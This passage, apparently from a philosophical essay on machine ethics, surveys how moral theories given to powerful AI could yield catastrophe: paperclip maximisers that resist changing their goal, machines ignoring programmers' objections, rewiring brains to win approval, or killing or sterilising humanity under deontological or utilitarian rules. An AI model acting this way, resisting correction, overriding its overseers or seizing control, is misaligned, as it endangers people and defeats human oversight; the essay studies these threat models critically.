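The thought experiment supports premise 3 but not premise 2, because it assumes that the genie is powerful. Danaher noted that some people think designers could confine a superintelligent AI to keep it from acting on the world. He regarded premise 1 as relatively uncontroversial. Others have questioned how readily powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humans. Svarc (2025), for example, argued in *Defending Alignment* that a recent paper on AI risk had failed to substantiate the claim that it readily would. Countries with opposing goals, for instance, often remain at peace, though partly because each can hurt the other, and humans might be unable to deter a genie.

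Even the support for premise 3 is indirect. Danaher considered the naive reply that designers could easily give an AI the best available moral values or rules, and that an AI with them would not be unfriendly to humans. The genie cases challenge the claim that such an AI would be friendly. Muehlhauser and Helm's doubts about machines that learn morality from examples challenge the claim that giving an AI good values would be easy. Such a machine could learn an accidental pattern in its examples, and a very powerful one would create situations unlike any it had learned from.

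However, a few bad theories are not enough to make premise 3 likely, because designers might choose a better theory or none. Muehlhauser and Helm admitted that they could not show that every theory would fail, and they left many untested, including rule utilitarianism and Ross's *prima facie* duties. They invited readers to put these through their "machine superoptimizer test", keeping the machine's power and literalness in mind. They preferred a machine that worked out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected on their values, which is close to asking it to carry out reflective equilibrium for humanity. They acknowledged that nobody knew whose values it should start from, or how far different people's values would converge.

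### Small differences between consequentialist theories

Naming a theory also leaves much undecided. Consequentialist theories judge acts by their results, but in *Which consequentialism?* (2009), Shulman and colleagues described "free variables" within consequentialism, which are settings on which intuitions conflict. LessWrong's *Moral divergence*, which summarizes the paper, gives examples. Hedonists disagree about how much each experience is worth, and preference utilitarians disagree about whether a preference must actually be satisfied or whether the person need only feel that it is. Utilitarians of all kinds have to choose between adding up people's well-being and averaging it.

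Adding and averaging people's well-being usually give the same advice, because most decisions hardly affect who exists. If two people have a well-being of 9 and eight have a well-being of 6, the total is 66 and the average is 6.6. A medicine that raises everybody by one point would bring the total to 76 and the average to 7.6, so supporters of both theories would hand it out.

Now give the choice to a machine that can also kill people painlessly or create new ones:

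| Option | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 66 | 6.6 |
| Hand out the medicine | 76 | 7.6 |
| Kill the eight less happy people | 18 | 9.0 |
| Create 1,000 people with a well-being of 1 | 1,066 | about 1.1 |

A machine that maximises average well-being would kill eight people, while one that maximises total well-being would create many people whose lives are barely worth living. A defender of averaging could count well-being over whole lifetimes, so that cutting a life short lowers the average, but designers would then have another setting to get right.

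According to LessWrong, Shulman and colleagues argued that the choice between versions of utilitarianism matters for a machine, even though human utilitarians of different schools behave much alike. Psychological research suggests that people's moral decisions come largely from unconscious intuitions and that the principles they cite are mostly rationalisations. If so, two utilitarians who disagree about whether to maximise average or total welfare both refrain from murder because they share an intuition against it. A machine built only on the explicit theory would have no such intuition, so its behaviour could differ greatly from that of a machine built on a different version. Shulman and colleagues concluded that machine ethics has to draw on moral psychology as well as on theory.

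### Would a preference utilitarian machine do what nobody wants?

Caspar Oesterheld was more hopeful in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. He agreed that a machine would apply a principle far more rigidly than people do, and observed that critics usually respond by naming a consequence they say nobody wants, such as dictatorship, killing people for their organs, or so much happiness that life becomes boring. Oesterheld argued that preference utilitarianism, which aims to fulfil preferences, can easily answer this objection, because a machine devoted to fulfilling preferences would not bring about something nobody wants. It might also have to follow strict rules instead of calculating consequences if people preferred that.

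This idea is attractive because designers don't have to list everything that humans value. They only have to define what it means for a being to have a preference, and the machine can find out the rest. In the organ case, if most people strongly object to living in a society where surgeons kill patients, the machine includes that objection in its calculation, where it may outweigh the five patients' wish to live. But Oesterheld allowed that some people's preferences can be overridden when those of others, including children, foreigners and animals, are more important.

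Desire rewriting is a harder test. Suppose ten people each have a preference of strength 10 against having their brains rewired. After the operation, each would have a fully satisfied preference of strength 100 for lying on the ground. If the machine counts only the preferences that exist before it acts, the operation scores −100 and the machine leaves people alone. If it counts every preference that will ever exist, the operation scores 1,000 − 100 = 900, and the machine operates unless the lives people would otherwise have led score higher. The objection that nobody wants the operation is true beforehand but false afterwards, when everybody is content with it.

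Oesterheld's reply would hold here if the machine counted only present preferences. But people born next century have no preferences now, so the machine would keep the planet habitable for them only as far as people alive today wanted it to.

A different problem arises when somebody can manufacture preferences. Suppose 100 people live in a valley, and each has a preference of strength 10 for keeping it as it is, for a total of 1,000. A company runs copies of a digital mind that wants the whole valley turned into paperclips. Because this mind is much simpler than a human's, the machine gives each copy's preference a strength of 1. With 1,000 copies the two sides are equal. With 1,001 the machine starts dismantling the valley, and we can't object that nobody wants this, because the copies do.

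Giving the copies less weight only raises the number needed to produce this result. At a strength of 0.01 each, the company needs 100,001 copies instead of 1,001. Shulman and colleagues pointed out that anyone with enough hardware can copy software freely, so the first superintelligent program could soon have billions of duplicates.

Oesterheld could reply that the machine should stop the company before it makes the first copy, when 100 people object and hardly anyone is in favour. That works if the machine acts in time and does not count the preferences of minds that do not exist yet. If it does count them, it has a reason to make copies itself, preferably of minds whose wishes are very easy to satisfy. The machine could also count identical preferences only once, but then the 100 villagers' shared wish to keep their homes might count only once as well, and the company could avoid the rule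 by making each copy slightly different.

One could also deny that the copies matter morally. Oesterheld's theory makes this difficult, because he argued that there is no threshold below which a being counts for nothing. He thought that humans have stronger preferences than mice, and mice stronger ones than bacteria. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) proposes to avoid such conflicts by building AI that is provably not conscious. Without such proof, an AI that believed itself conscious could conclude that it was right to favour AI over humans in everything, even if that meant killing all humans. This would be "an actual alignment success", since the AI would be doing what its moral theory required. Making the copies non-conscious would settle the valley case for anyone who thinks that only conscious beings count, but not for a theory that gives some weight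 to anything with goals.

Someone might accept the verdict, arguing that 1,001 minds with real interests should outweigh 100 people. That argument would be more persuasive if the minds had lives of their own and had not been mass-produced to change the result. The theory lets whoever owns the most hardware decide what happens to everyone else.

### Can rules against harm lead to catastrophe?

All the disasters described so far, except those involving rules, come from maximising or minimising something. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) argues that deontological theories are less safe than they look. They look safer because they forbid certain kinds of act and most of them include strong duties not to harm people.

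He began with moderate deontology, on which reasons against causing harm are much stronger than reasons for conferring benefits, though not infinitely stronger. This explains why it is wrong to kill one person to save another but may be permissible to kill one to save a million. In D’Alessandro's version, the argument from this principle to anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong, goes:

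1. Procreation creates somebody who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. To cause somebody pain is to harm them, and to cause them pleasure is to benefit them.
3. Harmful acts are impermissible unless their benefits are dramatically greater than their harms.
4. The expected benefits of procreation to the person created are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. Therefore procreation is impermissible.

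Suppose a fairly happy life contains 70 units of pleasure and 20 of pain. If harms count ten times as much as benefits, the pain weighs 200 and the parents did wrong by having the child. If harms count twice as much, the pain weighs 40 and they did nothing wrong. D'Alessandro considered a weight of two as a possible fix, but worried that the theory becomes more like consequentialism as the weights of harms and benefits get closer to equal.

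An anti-natalist machine might do no more than refuse to help anyone have children, since most deontologists think that each agent should avoid doing wrong, not prevent everyone else's wrongdoing by any available means. But an agent can also have a duty to prevent its own future wrongs. Suppose the machine expects that people will make it help settle other planets or mass-produce digital minds. If its duty is to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole existence, killing or disabling about 10<sup>10</sup> people now may be better than helping to bring 10<sup>23</sup> or more into being. Some philosophers defend the view that an agent may violate a few rights to avoid violating more later.

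A stricter theory would forbid the killing. D'Alessandro thought the machine might then consider non-lethal sterilisation permissible, or try to persuade people to stop reproducing. It would need to convince only enough leaders for the rest to follow. He counted even such a voluntary extinction as a catastrophe, because people would have decided under the influence of a determined and perhaps superhumanly persuasive machine.

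Contractualism leads to similar dangers. On this view, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Parents impose serious harms on children who cannot consent in advance, while people who never come to exist have no claims, so the view might support a principle that required human extinction. Nearly everyone would probably reject such a principle, but D'Alessandro answered that a machine completely certain of its own principles might dismiss their objections as unreasonable. This danger comes less from contractualism than from the machine's certainty, which designers could try to correct.

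The danger of non-aggregative deontology comes from the theory itself. Its best-known defender, John Taurek, denied that the deaths of many people are a greater harm than the death of one, because no one person suffers more than their own death. Some supporters would toss a fair coin to choose between saving few and saving many. If the choice were between human extinction and the death of one person, extinction would have a 50% chance. Others would weight the coin by the numbers saved. A weighted coin would still leave a one-in-three chance of extinction when the alternative is the loss of half of humanity.

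### Objections to D’Alessandro's argument

Most deontologists are not anti-natalists, and some of the published discussion is about whether their principles imply anti-natalism. It centres on a more extreme argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. Almost any everyday act slightly changes when some children are conceived, and therefore which people will exist. The agent then helps to cause all the harms in those people's lives, but would only allow harms by staying still. If causing harm is worse than allowing it, and harms outweigh benefits, morality seems to require doing as little as possible.

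*Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* replies that deontologists are committed to this conclusion only if they are committed to anti-natalism. Since most of them reject anti-natalism, they can and should reject paralysis too. In a 2023 reply, Unruh argued that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the behaviour does not raise anyone's risk of harm in advance. For example, driving to the shops may change who is born next year without worsening any particular person's prospects. D'Alessandro thinks Unruh's answer to the paralysis argument is correct, but it does not obviously rescue moderate deontology from the shorter argument against procreation, because that argument does not use the distinction between causing and allowing harm.

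One referee asked whether a machine that put so much weight on avoiding harm would switch itself off. D'Alessandro replied that its designers might have disabled self-shutdown, perhaps after earlier systems kept shutting themselves down, or that its moral theory might allow it to act in advance to prevent future wrongs. Another referee asked why a machine should treat itself as responsible for what later versions of it do. D'Alessandro compared a slightly modified successor, with most of the same memories and beliefs, to a patient after brain surgery, who would usually count as the same person.

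These answers show that the catastrophe is possible, but only if the machine accepts the argument against procreation, expects to be used to create new lives, interprets its duties in a way that permits drastic prevention, and also has the power to act. D'Alessandro therefore concludes only that AI systems governed by standard deontology "need not be especially safe".

He also suspected that an ordinary person who found that a favourite theory condoned risking human extinction would take this as strong evidence against that version of the theory. People often revise their theories by this kind of reductio, but a machine that followed the theory exactly would take the risk. In a discussion of an earlier draft, D'Alessandro agreed with readers that a powerful AI might also exploit the wording of its rules in unpredictable ways, and stressed that its behaviour would depend on more than that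 wording.

### Moral behaviour and safe behaviour

The argument depends on a distinction between moral and safe AI. D'Alessandro calls an AI morally aligned only if it has rules that can evaluate almost any action it might take, those rules largely guide its behavior, and they have a good claim to being moral. An AI is safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people. A rude and dishonest chatbot can be safe if only a few thick-skinned researchers can talk to it. A machine that sacrificed human test subjects because the expected benefits were large enough could be following a serious moral theory, but it would be very unsafe.

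Morality and safety can conflict in much smaller matters. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a delivery robot that can reach a drowning person only if it risks pushing someone else off a bridge. Morality may require the rescue, but few engineers would call it safe. The paper proposes a system that designers can teach either to put safety constraints first or to override some of them for weightier moral reasons.

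D'Alessandro thinks safety should come first when the possible harm is catastrophic, and he gives four reasons. People can usually undo a safety measure, but not extinction. What is morally best may not be what one should do all things considered. There may be no objective moral truths, but people clearly have practical reasons to protect their future. Finally, he takes seriously Bernard Williams's suggestion that loyalty to humanity would justify resisting wise and benevolent aliens who had decided the universe would be better without us.

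Someone who thinks that morality always overrides other considerations will reject some of these reasons but can still accept the one about irreversible harm. Before trusting a machine's verdict that humanity should end, people would have to be confident that its principles were correct, that training had instilled them, that the machine applied them correctly, and that its shortcuts were accurate when it could not apply them directly. Even if each of these had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66%, which is far too low for an irreversible decision.

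Designers could try to make a moral machine safe by adding an absolute ban on dangerous acts to its moral theory, but the ban is hard to formulate. If it covers every act with any chance of causing serious harm, it rules out nearly everything. If it covers only acts above some level of risk, designers have to choose the level, and they still need a way to rank the acts it forbids. A machine that must cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction needs a way to determine which is worse, and the ban alone doesn't distinguish between them.

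## What does the paperclip maximiser show about consistency?

The paperclip maximiser's behaviour shows what consistency can guarantee on its own because, unlike a machine that maximises pleasure or minimises harm, it follows a rule that nobody holds for moral reasons.

The best-known early version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change this goal and turn first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had written on a mailing list about an intelligence devoted to making endless paperclips in March 2003, a few months before Bostrom's paper appeared.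 Bostrom may already have written the paper by then, so the dates don't show who thought of the idea first.

In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers make a mistake when they design the machine's goals. According to the online entry *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky has since said he meant a machine that ended up with an alien goal even though its makers gave it a different one. A tester could find the first mistake by reading what the programmers wrote, but finding the second would require working out the machine's real goal from its behaviour or inner workings.

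Bostrom used the paperclip maximiser to show that very intelligent machines need not share human motives. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised this as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake). If a paperclip maximiser is even possible, then enough intelligence does not always bring good values. Whether anyone is likely to build one is a separate question. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people overstate the danger because they treat hostile goals as likely when they have only been shown to be possible.

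The paperclip maximiser can also be used to check moral tests. Software testers sometimes put a deliberate fault into a program to see whether their tests find it. "Make as many paperclips as possible" can serve as a deliberate fault in ethics, because nobody has a reason to defend its verdicts. A test that it passes cannot rule out monstrous procedures.

### Testing the paperclip maximiser for contradictions

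The paperclip maximiser's decision procedure might read: "For each option, estimate how many paperclips there will ever be if the machine chooses it. An option is permissible if no other option has a higher expected number, and forbidden otherwise." Suppose the machine controls a town with 50,000 residents and 20,000 cars, and nobody can resist it. A paperclip weighs about a gram, a car contains perhaps 900 kilograms of steel, and a human body contains about four grams of iron.

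| Option | Paperclips |
|---|---|
| Run the local factory as usual | 10,000,000 |
| Melt down the cars | 18,000,000,000 |
| Melt down the cars and extract the residents' iron | 18,000,200,000 |

The procedure requires the third option. It kills 50,000 people to raise output by about a thousandth of one per cent.

None of this involves a contradiction. As with "save the most lives", each option gets a single number, so the verdicts cannot conflict or form a cycle. If two options tie, both are permissible, so the procedure still gives a verdict.

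The procedure is also consistent over time. If the machine changed its goal, there would be fewer paperclips in the future, so it has a reason to keep the goal. Bostrom used this argument to reassure people that a friendly machine would stay friendly, since a true friend does not try to become somebody who wants to hurt you. The argument applies equally to a machine whose goal is to make paperclips.

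The paperclip maximiser also passes invariance tests, because the weather, the order of the options and the identity of the user do not change its verdict unless they affect the number of paperclips. It favours no one, and would melt down its own spare parts if that raised the total. It seems to meet the formal requirement that Hooker and Kim place on an agent's reasons, because it could still act on its reasons if every other machine acted on them too.

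The weak point is the word "paperclip". In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) asked whether staples count as paperclips, or clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy they would snap when used. A definition that both required and prohibited clips under 20 nanometres would be incoherent, and a consistency test would catch it. But the designers could make it consistent by choosing either answer, and the residents would still die.

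### A kinder procedure that fails

Suppose a machine chooses care plans for a patient. It scores each plan from 1 to 3 on three duties and, between any two plans, prefers the one that scores higher on more duties.

| Plan | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Plan B beats plan A on doing good and autonomy. Plan C beats plan B on avoiding harm and autonomy. But plan A beats plan C on avoiding harm and doing good, so the preferences form a cycle.

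Suppose the patient is on plan A, each change of plan costs £10 from the care budget, and the machine judges any improvement to be worth £10. It pays to move from A to B, then to C, then back to A. The patient is now on the original plan with £30 less in the care budget. After a hundred rounds the machine has wasted £3,000, although it judged every change worthwhile. Philosophers call this a money pump. A more cautious machine might predict the loop and refuse to move, but it would still have no best plan, because for every plan there is another that it prefers.

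Nobody can lead the paperclip maximiser through three trades, each for a fee, that return it to where it started with less money. It accepts a trade only if the expected number of paperclips, after it has paid the fee, is higher than before, so each trade raises that number.

The care machine would still be much better to have in a hospital than the paperclip maximiser. All three of its plans may be decent, and its fault is easy to fix. If it added up the scores instead, each plan would total 6 and it could choose any of them. A consistency test rejects the care machine and accepts the machine that kills a town for 200,000 paperclips, because the test checks only whether an agent defeats its own aims, not whether its verdicts are monstrous.

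### Coherent people with terrible aims

David Hume made the same point about people in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. He thought that reason discovers facts and ways to achieve our aims, while desires supply the aims. In his view, a preference is contrary to reason only when it rests on a false belief or leads somebody to choose means that will not work.

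Moral realists, who think some things matter whether or not anyone cares about them, can accept that this preference contains no contradiction. They would add that everybody else's lives are an overwhelming reason to which whoever has the preference is failing to respond. Anti-realists, who think what matters depends on what people value, can find the preference just as appalling without having to say that the person has overlooked a fact or reasoned badly.

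Derek Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is harder to classify. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those on future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit, a realist, thought this indifference was plainly irrational, since the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is.

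Sharon Street defended the anti-realist reading in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), and called imaginary people with bizarre but fully consistent values "ideally coherent eccentrics". She described a woman, Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday, knowing that she will be horrified that day and try to cancel. To get her way, Hortense has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems irrational, but she is also incoherent, because what she wants on Monday conflicts with what she wants on Tuesday.

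Street then described a coherent version, Indy, whose species evolved to become detached from pain every seventh day, like a monk walking on hot coals. Indy feels pain on Tuesdays but doesn't mind it before, during or afterwards. It is much less obvious that he is making a mistake.

In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Richard Chappell (2009) objected that Indy differs from Parfit's man because Indy's Tuesday pains do not make him suffer. Chappell proposed a case that removes this difference. Indy must choose between two things a machine will do to him: make him suffer intensely on Tuesday, after brainwashing him into thinking it is Wednesday, or make him suffer moderately on Wednesday. If he chooses to suffer on Wednesday, he was never indifferent to Tuesday suffering. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit's man.

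Chappell's improved example makes the limits of consistency clearer. A man who always ranks suffering on Tuesdays as unimportant, even when it is Tuesday, has one fixed ranking and would pass every test that the paperclip maximiser passes. We can fault him only by saying that suffering matters on Tuesdays too. Most people will say so, but their judgement about what matters is then independent of consistency.

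Allan Gibbard applied the point to cruelty in a 1999 reply to Christine Korsgaard. Following Kant, she had argued that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to valuing other people. Gibbard answered that a Caligula whose sole aim was to maximise suffering could be thoroughly coherent. A realist can say that Caligula has a strong reason to stop but does not see it. On a view like Street's, nothing in Caligula's own values gives him a reason to stop, though his victims and everyone who cares about them have excellent reasons to stop him.

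Realists think the paperclip maximiser has missed something, while anti-realists think it merely cares about something else. A designer can decide not to rely on consistency tests without settling this disagreement. Bostrom pointed out that orthogonality could hold even if there were moral facts that moved every fully rational agent who understood them, because a machine might be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those facts.

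### Would the machine notice that something was wrong?

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that machines of this general kind are too incoherent to be dangerous. He criticised two scenarios. In one, a machine maximises human happiness by putting everybody on a dopamine drip. In the other, a machine that learned to value smiles fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. He asked how a machine could be clever enough to overpower humanity yet believe that benevolence might require doing something violent to people against their will.

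Loosemore argued that such a machine would know that many of its concepts are vague, that its probabilities can be wrong and that it has to cut its calculations short. Yet for the disaster stories to work, it must answer "I don't care" when its programmers tell it that its reasoning has gone wrong. Loosemore called the assumption behind this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and found it in the "literalness" of Muehlhauser and Helm's Golem Genie. A machine that followed the doctrine while knowing that it was fallible would contain a contradiction. He expected it to notice this and redesign itself to take more of the context into account.

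This argument works for a machine whose goal is to do what its programmers intended, because their protest is evidence that its plan will fail, and ignoring them would defeat its own aim. But the paperclip maximiser's goal does not mention anybody's intentions. It can accept that its programmers never wanted this and still have no reason to stop. It would take account of a warning about a flaw in its factory design, because its beliefs about how to make paperclips can be wrong.

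Loosemore also discussed a proposal to have the machine check its plans with the programmers. Yudkowsky had warned that a machine told to maximise their satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore replied that a machine told to ask first should not rewire anyone before asking. Both can be right, since they are describing different instructions. An instruction to ask before acting rules out the rewiring, but an instruction to maximise approval favours it if honest explanation would win over 60% of the programmers and surgery would win over all of them.

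His doubt that anyone would build a rigid maximiser was better founded. He observed that no machine with an explicit list of goals and a logical reasoning engine had come close to human intelligence, whereas some seven billion human brains work by balancing many weak constraints at once. Language models, which are neural networks, are also closer to his second design. The paperclip maximiser is therefore less convincing as a forecast, but it still works as a counterexample. Balancing many constraints also does not guarantee decency, since the historical Caligula had a human brain.

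### Does coherence lead to ethics?

Where Loosemore argued that a monstrous machine would be incoherent, Petersen argued that the search for coherence could make a machine good. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Designers cannot write out a complex goal in full, so a superintelligence has to learn what its goal is.
2. It needs a standard to learn by. If the standard is some further goal, that was its real goal all along. A better candidate is overall coherence among its beliefs and the possible versions of its goal.
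3. A coherent agent cooperates with its future selves. Software can copy and alter itself, so there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant.
4. The same connection runs backwards to the machine's designers, whose purposes help to determine its own.
5. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and those of other people either, so the machine has to reconcile everybody's goals. That is close to ethical reasoning.

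By the fourth step the paperclip maximiser is already less dangerous. It has worked out why people want paperclips and makes useful ones, which means leaving some paper and some people to use the paperclips.

Petersen used Hortense to support the third step. She plots against her Tuesday self so ruthlessly that she hardly seems to be one agent, which suggests that real agents need goals that fit together over time. The paperclip maximiser's goals do fit together, because it wants the same thing every day. It can decide whether to help a copy of itself by asking whether the copy will make paperclips, without needing a theory of personal identity.

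The backward step is the hardest to accept. People can learn that they have sexual desires because those desires led their ancestors to reproduce, and still use contraception without being incoherent. Knowing where a goal came from does not by itself give anyone a reason to serve the purposes behind it. Petersen had in mind a machine that is still unsure what its goal is, and such a machine might treat its designers' purposes as evidence. But somebody has to build it to do that, and a machine could also learn other people's goals in order to obstruct them.

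He was modest about the conclusion because the argument needs several plausible claims to be true together, and he put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also allowed an exception for simple goals. He conceded that "we would still be in serious trouble" if designers could specify one kind of paperclip exactly, including its alloy, shape and size, because the machine would then have nothing to learn.

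### Two senses of intelligence

Another objection concerns the meaning of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstructed the usual argument that AI could end humanity from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They thought each premise was true on some reading. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, the human kind but more of it. The orthogonality premise concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goals one already has. If the two premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion does not follow.

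In Müller and Cannon's view, using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help. Humans can reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine with general intelligence should be able to as well, which makes orthogonality doubtful. A purely instrumental machine might instead resemble a chess program that knows nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the world outside its task, and they asked why it wouldn't then examine its own goals too.

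Müller and Cannon illustrated this with a superintelligent player of the board game Go. People who fear such machines suppose it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and conclude that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently cannot think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon saw no principled reason why it could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

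Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answered that the machine can consider all of these thoughts but rejects some because, as it understands them, they are false. For a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everybody leaves the number of wins unchanged, its utility is exactly zero, not negative. More intelligence will not make the machine accept a falsehood, just as it would not make anyone believe the moon is made of green cheese.

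The same applies to revising a final goal. Suppose the paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips, so it nearly always keeps the old one. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine promises a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser converts to ecosystem preservation and threatens destruction if it refuses. The maximiser converts because that yields more paperclips.

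Müller and Cannon could object that this assumes a machine must judge goals by the goal it already has, which is the claim they dispute. Häggström admitted that his reasoning was somewhat circular. It would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them compelled it to act on them, all at once. He called this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubted it but did not rule it out.

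Suppose the paperclip maximiser does reflect on its goal and gives it up. Moral insight would have changed it, since there was no inconsistency to remove. Müller and Cannon include the idea that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones in their list of thoughts the Go player cannot have. The paperclip maximiser could accept that idea without changing its behaviour.

Even if the tall order were met, it might not save anyone. Häggström recalled a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) that supposes hedonistic utilitarianism is objectively true. A machine that discovered this would have strong moral reasons to act like the pleasure maximiser and turn all the matter it could reach, including people, into hedonium, the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure.

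### The paperclip maximiser and the total utilitarian

Joe Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, on how people should treat agents whose values differ from theirs, starts from the likeness between hedonium and paperclips. Carlsmith observed that Clippy, as the maximiser is nicknamed, looks a lot like a total utilitarian. Both want to fill the universe with one favourite pattern, paperclips for Clippy and hedonium for the utilitarian, and in theory both would, given enough power, take human bodies apart for materials to make it.

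A utilitarian can reasonably reply that maximising pleasure differs from maximising paperclips because pleasure is worth having and a heap of unused paperclips is not. But that is a claim about value, and a consistency test cannot tell the two procedures apart, since both give each outcome a number and choose the highest. The paperclip case therefore does not refute maximising theories by itself. Anyone using it against them has to find out whether people object to the worthless product or to what the machine does to get it.

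One way to find out is to change the product. Most people would still object if the machine killed everybody to make room for something delightful. Carlsmith thought that human ethics includes what he called niceness, as well as a view about the best use of matter. Nice agents give some intrinsic weight to what others want, and they respect boundaries such as people's bodies and property. He thought that other things should count besides others' preferences, partly because some people are sadists.

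Carlsmith also imagined a nonviolent community of people who love paperclips, obey the law, treat their neighbours kindly and fill their garages with paperclips. Their goal is as pointless as the machine's, but a liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. If they grew rich by fair means and came to own most of the universe, Carlsmith would consider their use of it a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of wrong from killing everyone and taking their things.

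These variations suggest that much of the horror comes from the killing, and that part of the horror counts against total utilitarianism as well as the paperclip maximiser. A utilitarian can accept the verdict, or keep the theory as a criterion of rightness and give machines a different procedure. Adding a rule against killing may not be enough if the rule gives way when the stakes are high. Suppose the rule forbids killing unless the act produces at least a million lives' worth of good for each person killed. Killing all eight billion people would then require 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> lives' worth of good. Carlsmith cites an estimate of about twenty billion galaxies within reach, so pleasure worth 400,000 lives in each galaxy would be enough. A rule that counted lives saved but ignored pleasure created would avoid this result.

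## Can every case be checked by proof?

However many cases a tester runs, the next one could still produce an absurd verdict. A proof can cover a whole class of cases at once, as the earlier proof did in showing that "save the most lives" never ranks options in a circle. Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to software by proving mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case its model covers.

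### Model checking and theorem proving

A model checker searches every situation in a simplified description of a system. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) gives the example of a robot that should stop if it believes there is an obstacle and follow a path if it believes there is a path. The property to prove is that the robot always tries to stop when it believes there is an obstacle. Each belief can be present or absent, so the model contains four situations, and the checker runs the program in all of them. If the programmer puts the path rule first, the robot follows the path even when it also believes there is an obstacle, and the checker reports this situation as a countermodel. If the stopping rule comes first, the program passes in all four situations, which proves the property.

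"Every case" here means four combinations of the robot's beliefs. The proof doesn't cover a glass door that the robot's camera misses, because the model starts from what the robot believes. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) accept this limit in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They write that nobody can show that a machine always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, but one can show that it acts for the right reasons. The search also grows quickly, because each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of situations, so 20 facts give more than a million.

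A theorem prover starts from axioms and derives a claim step by step, as in a geometry proof. It doesn't check situations one by one, so it can cover infinitely many. If it finds no proof, the claim may be false or merely hard to prove. Software can sometimes show that the claim is false by building small imaginary worlds and looking for a countermodel, a world in which the axioms hold and the claim fails. For example, the claim "if Ann has a duty, everyone has it" holds in a world that contains only Ann, but the software can add Ben and give the duty only to Ann.

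### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a fault in their own smart-home program, which could turn on the lights and try to evacuate the house. The program followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a harm as a means to a good end. They expected it to turn on the lights and get everybody out if a fire started at night. Instead, it ruled this out because having the lights on counted as a small harm.

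The program worked from a causal model. Dennis and Fisher list the first four lines below, and Dennis adds the last in her slides:

- The lights are on if the program turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave the house if the program attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave the house or there is no danger in it.
- There is danger in the house if there is a fire.

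Having the lights on is worth −1, because it uses resources, and people being safe is worth +10. Anything without a listed value counts as 0. The model also records what each action is meant to achieve. Turning on the lights is meant to get the lights on, and attempting an evacuation is meant to get people to leave. One thing causes another if both are true and the second would be false without the first.

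An action is permissible only if it meets all five conditions. For a fire at night, with the program both turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation, they come out as follows:

| Condition | Lights and evacuation at night | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The action itself has no negative value | Neither action has a listed value | Pass |
| No intended consequence has negative value | "Lights on" is intended and worth −1 | Fail |
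| Some intended consequence has positive value | "Lights on" is worth −1 and "people leave" 0 | Fail |
| No negative consequence is a means to a positive one | Without the lights nobody could see, leave or be safe | Fail |
| The total value is positive | 10 − 1 = 9 | Pass |

Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure only to the condition about means, but the model they print also violates two other conditions. They call it a simplified version, so the original may not have violated those two.

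None of the other options has a positive total either. Turning on the lights without evacuating scores −1. Attempting an evacuation in the dark scores 0, since nobody can see to leave, and so does doing nothing. The procedure therefore permits no option. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) say in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* that Juno, the system they built, does nothing in such cases, so the people would stay in the burning house.

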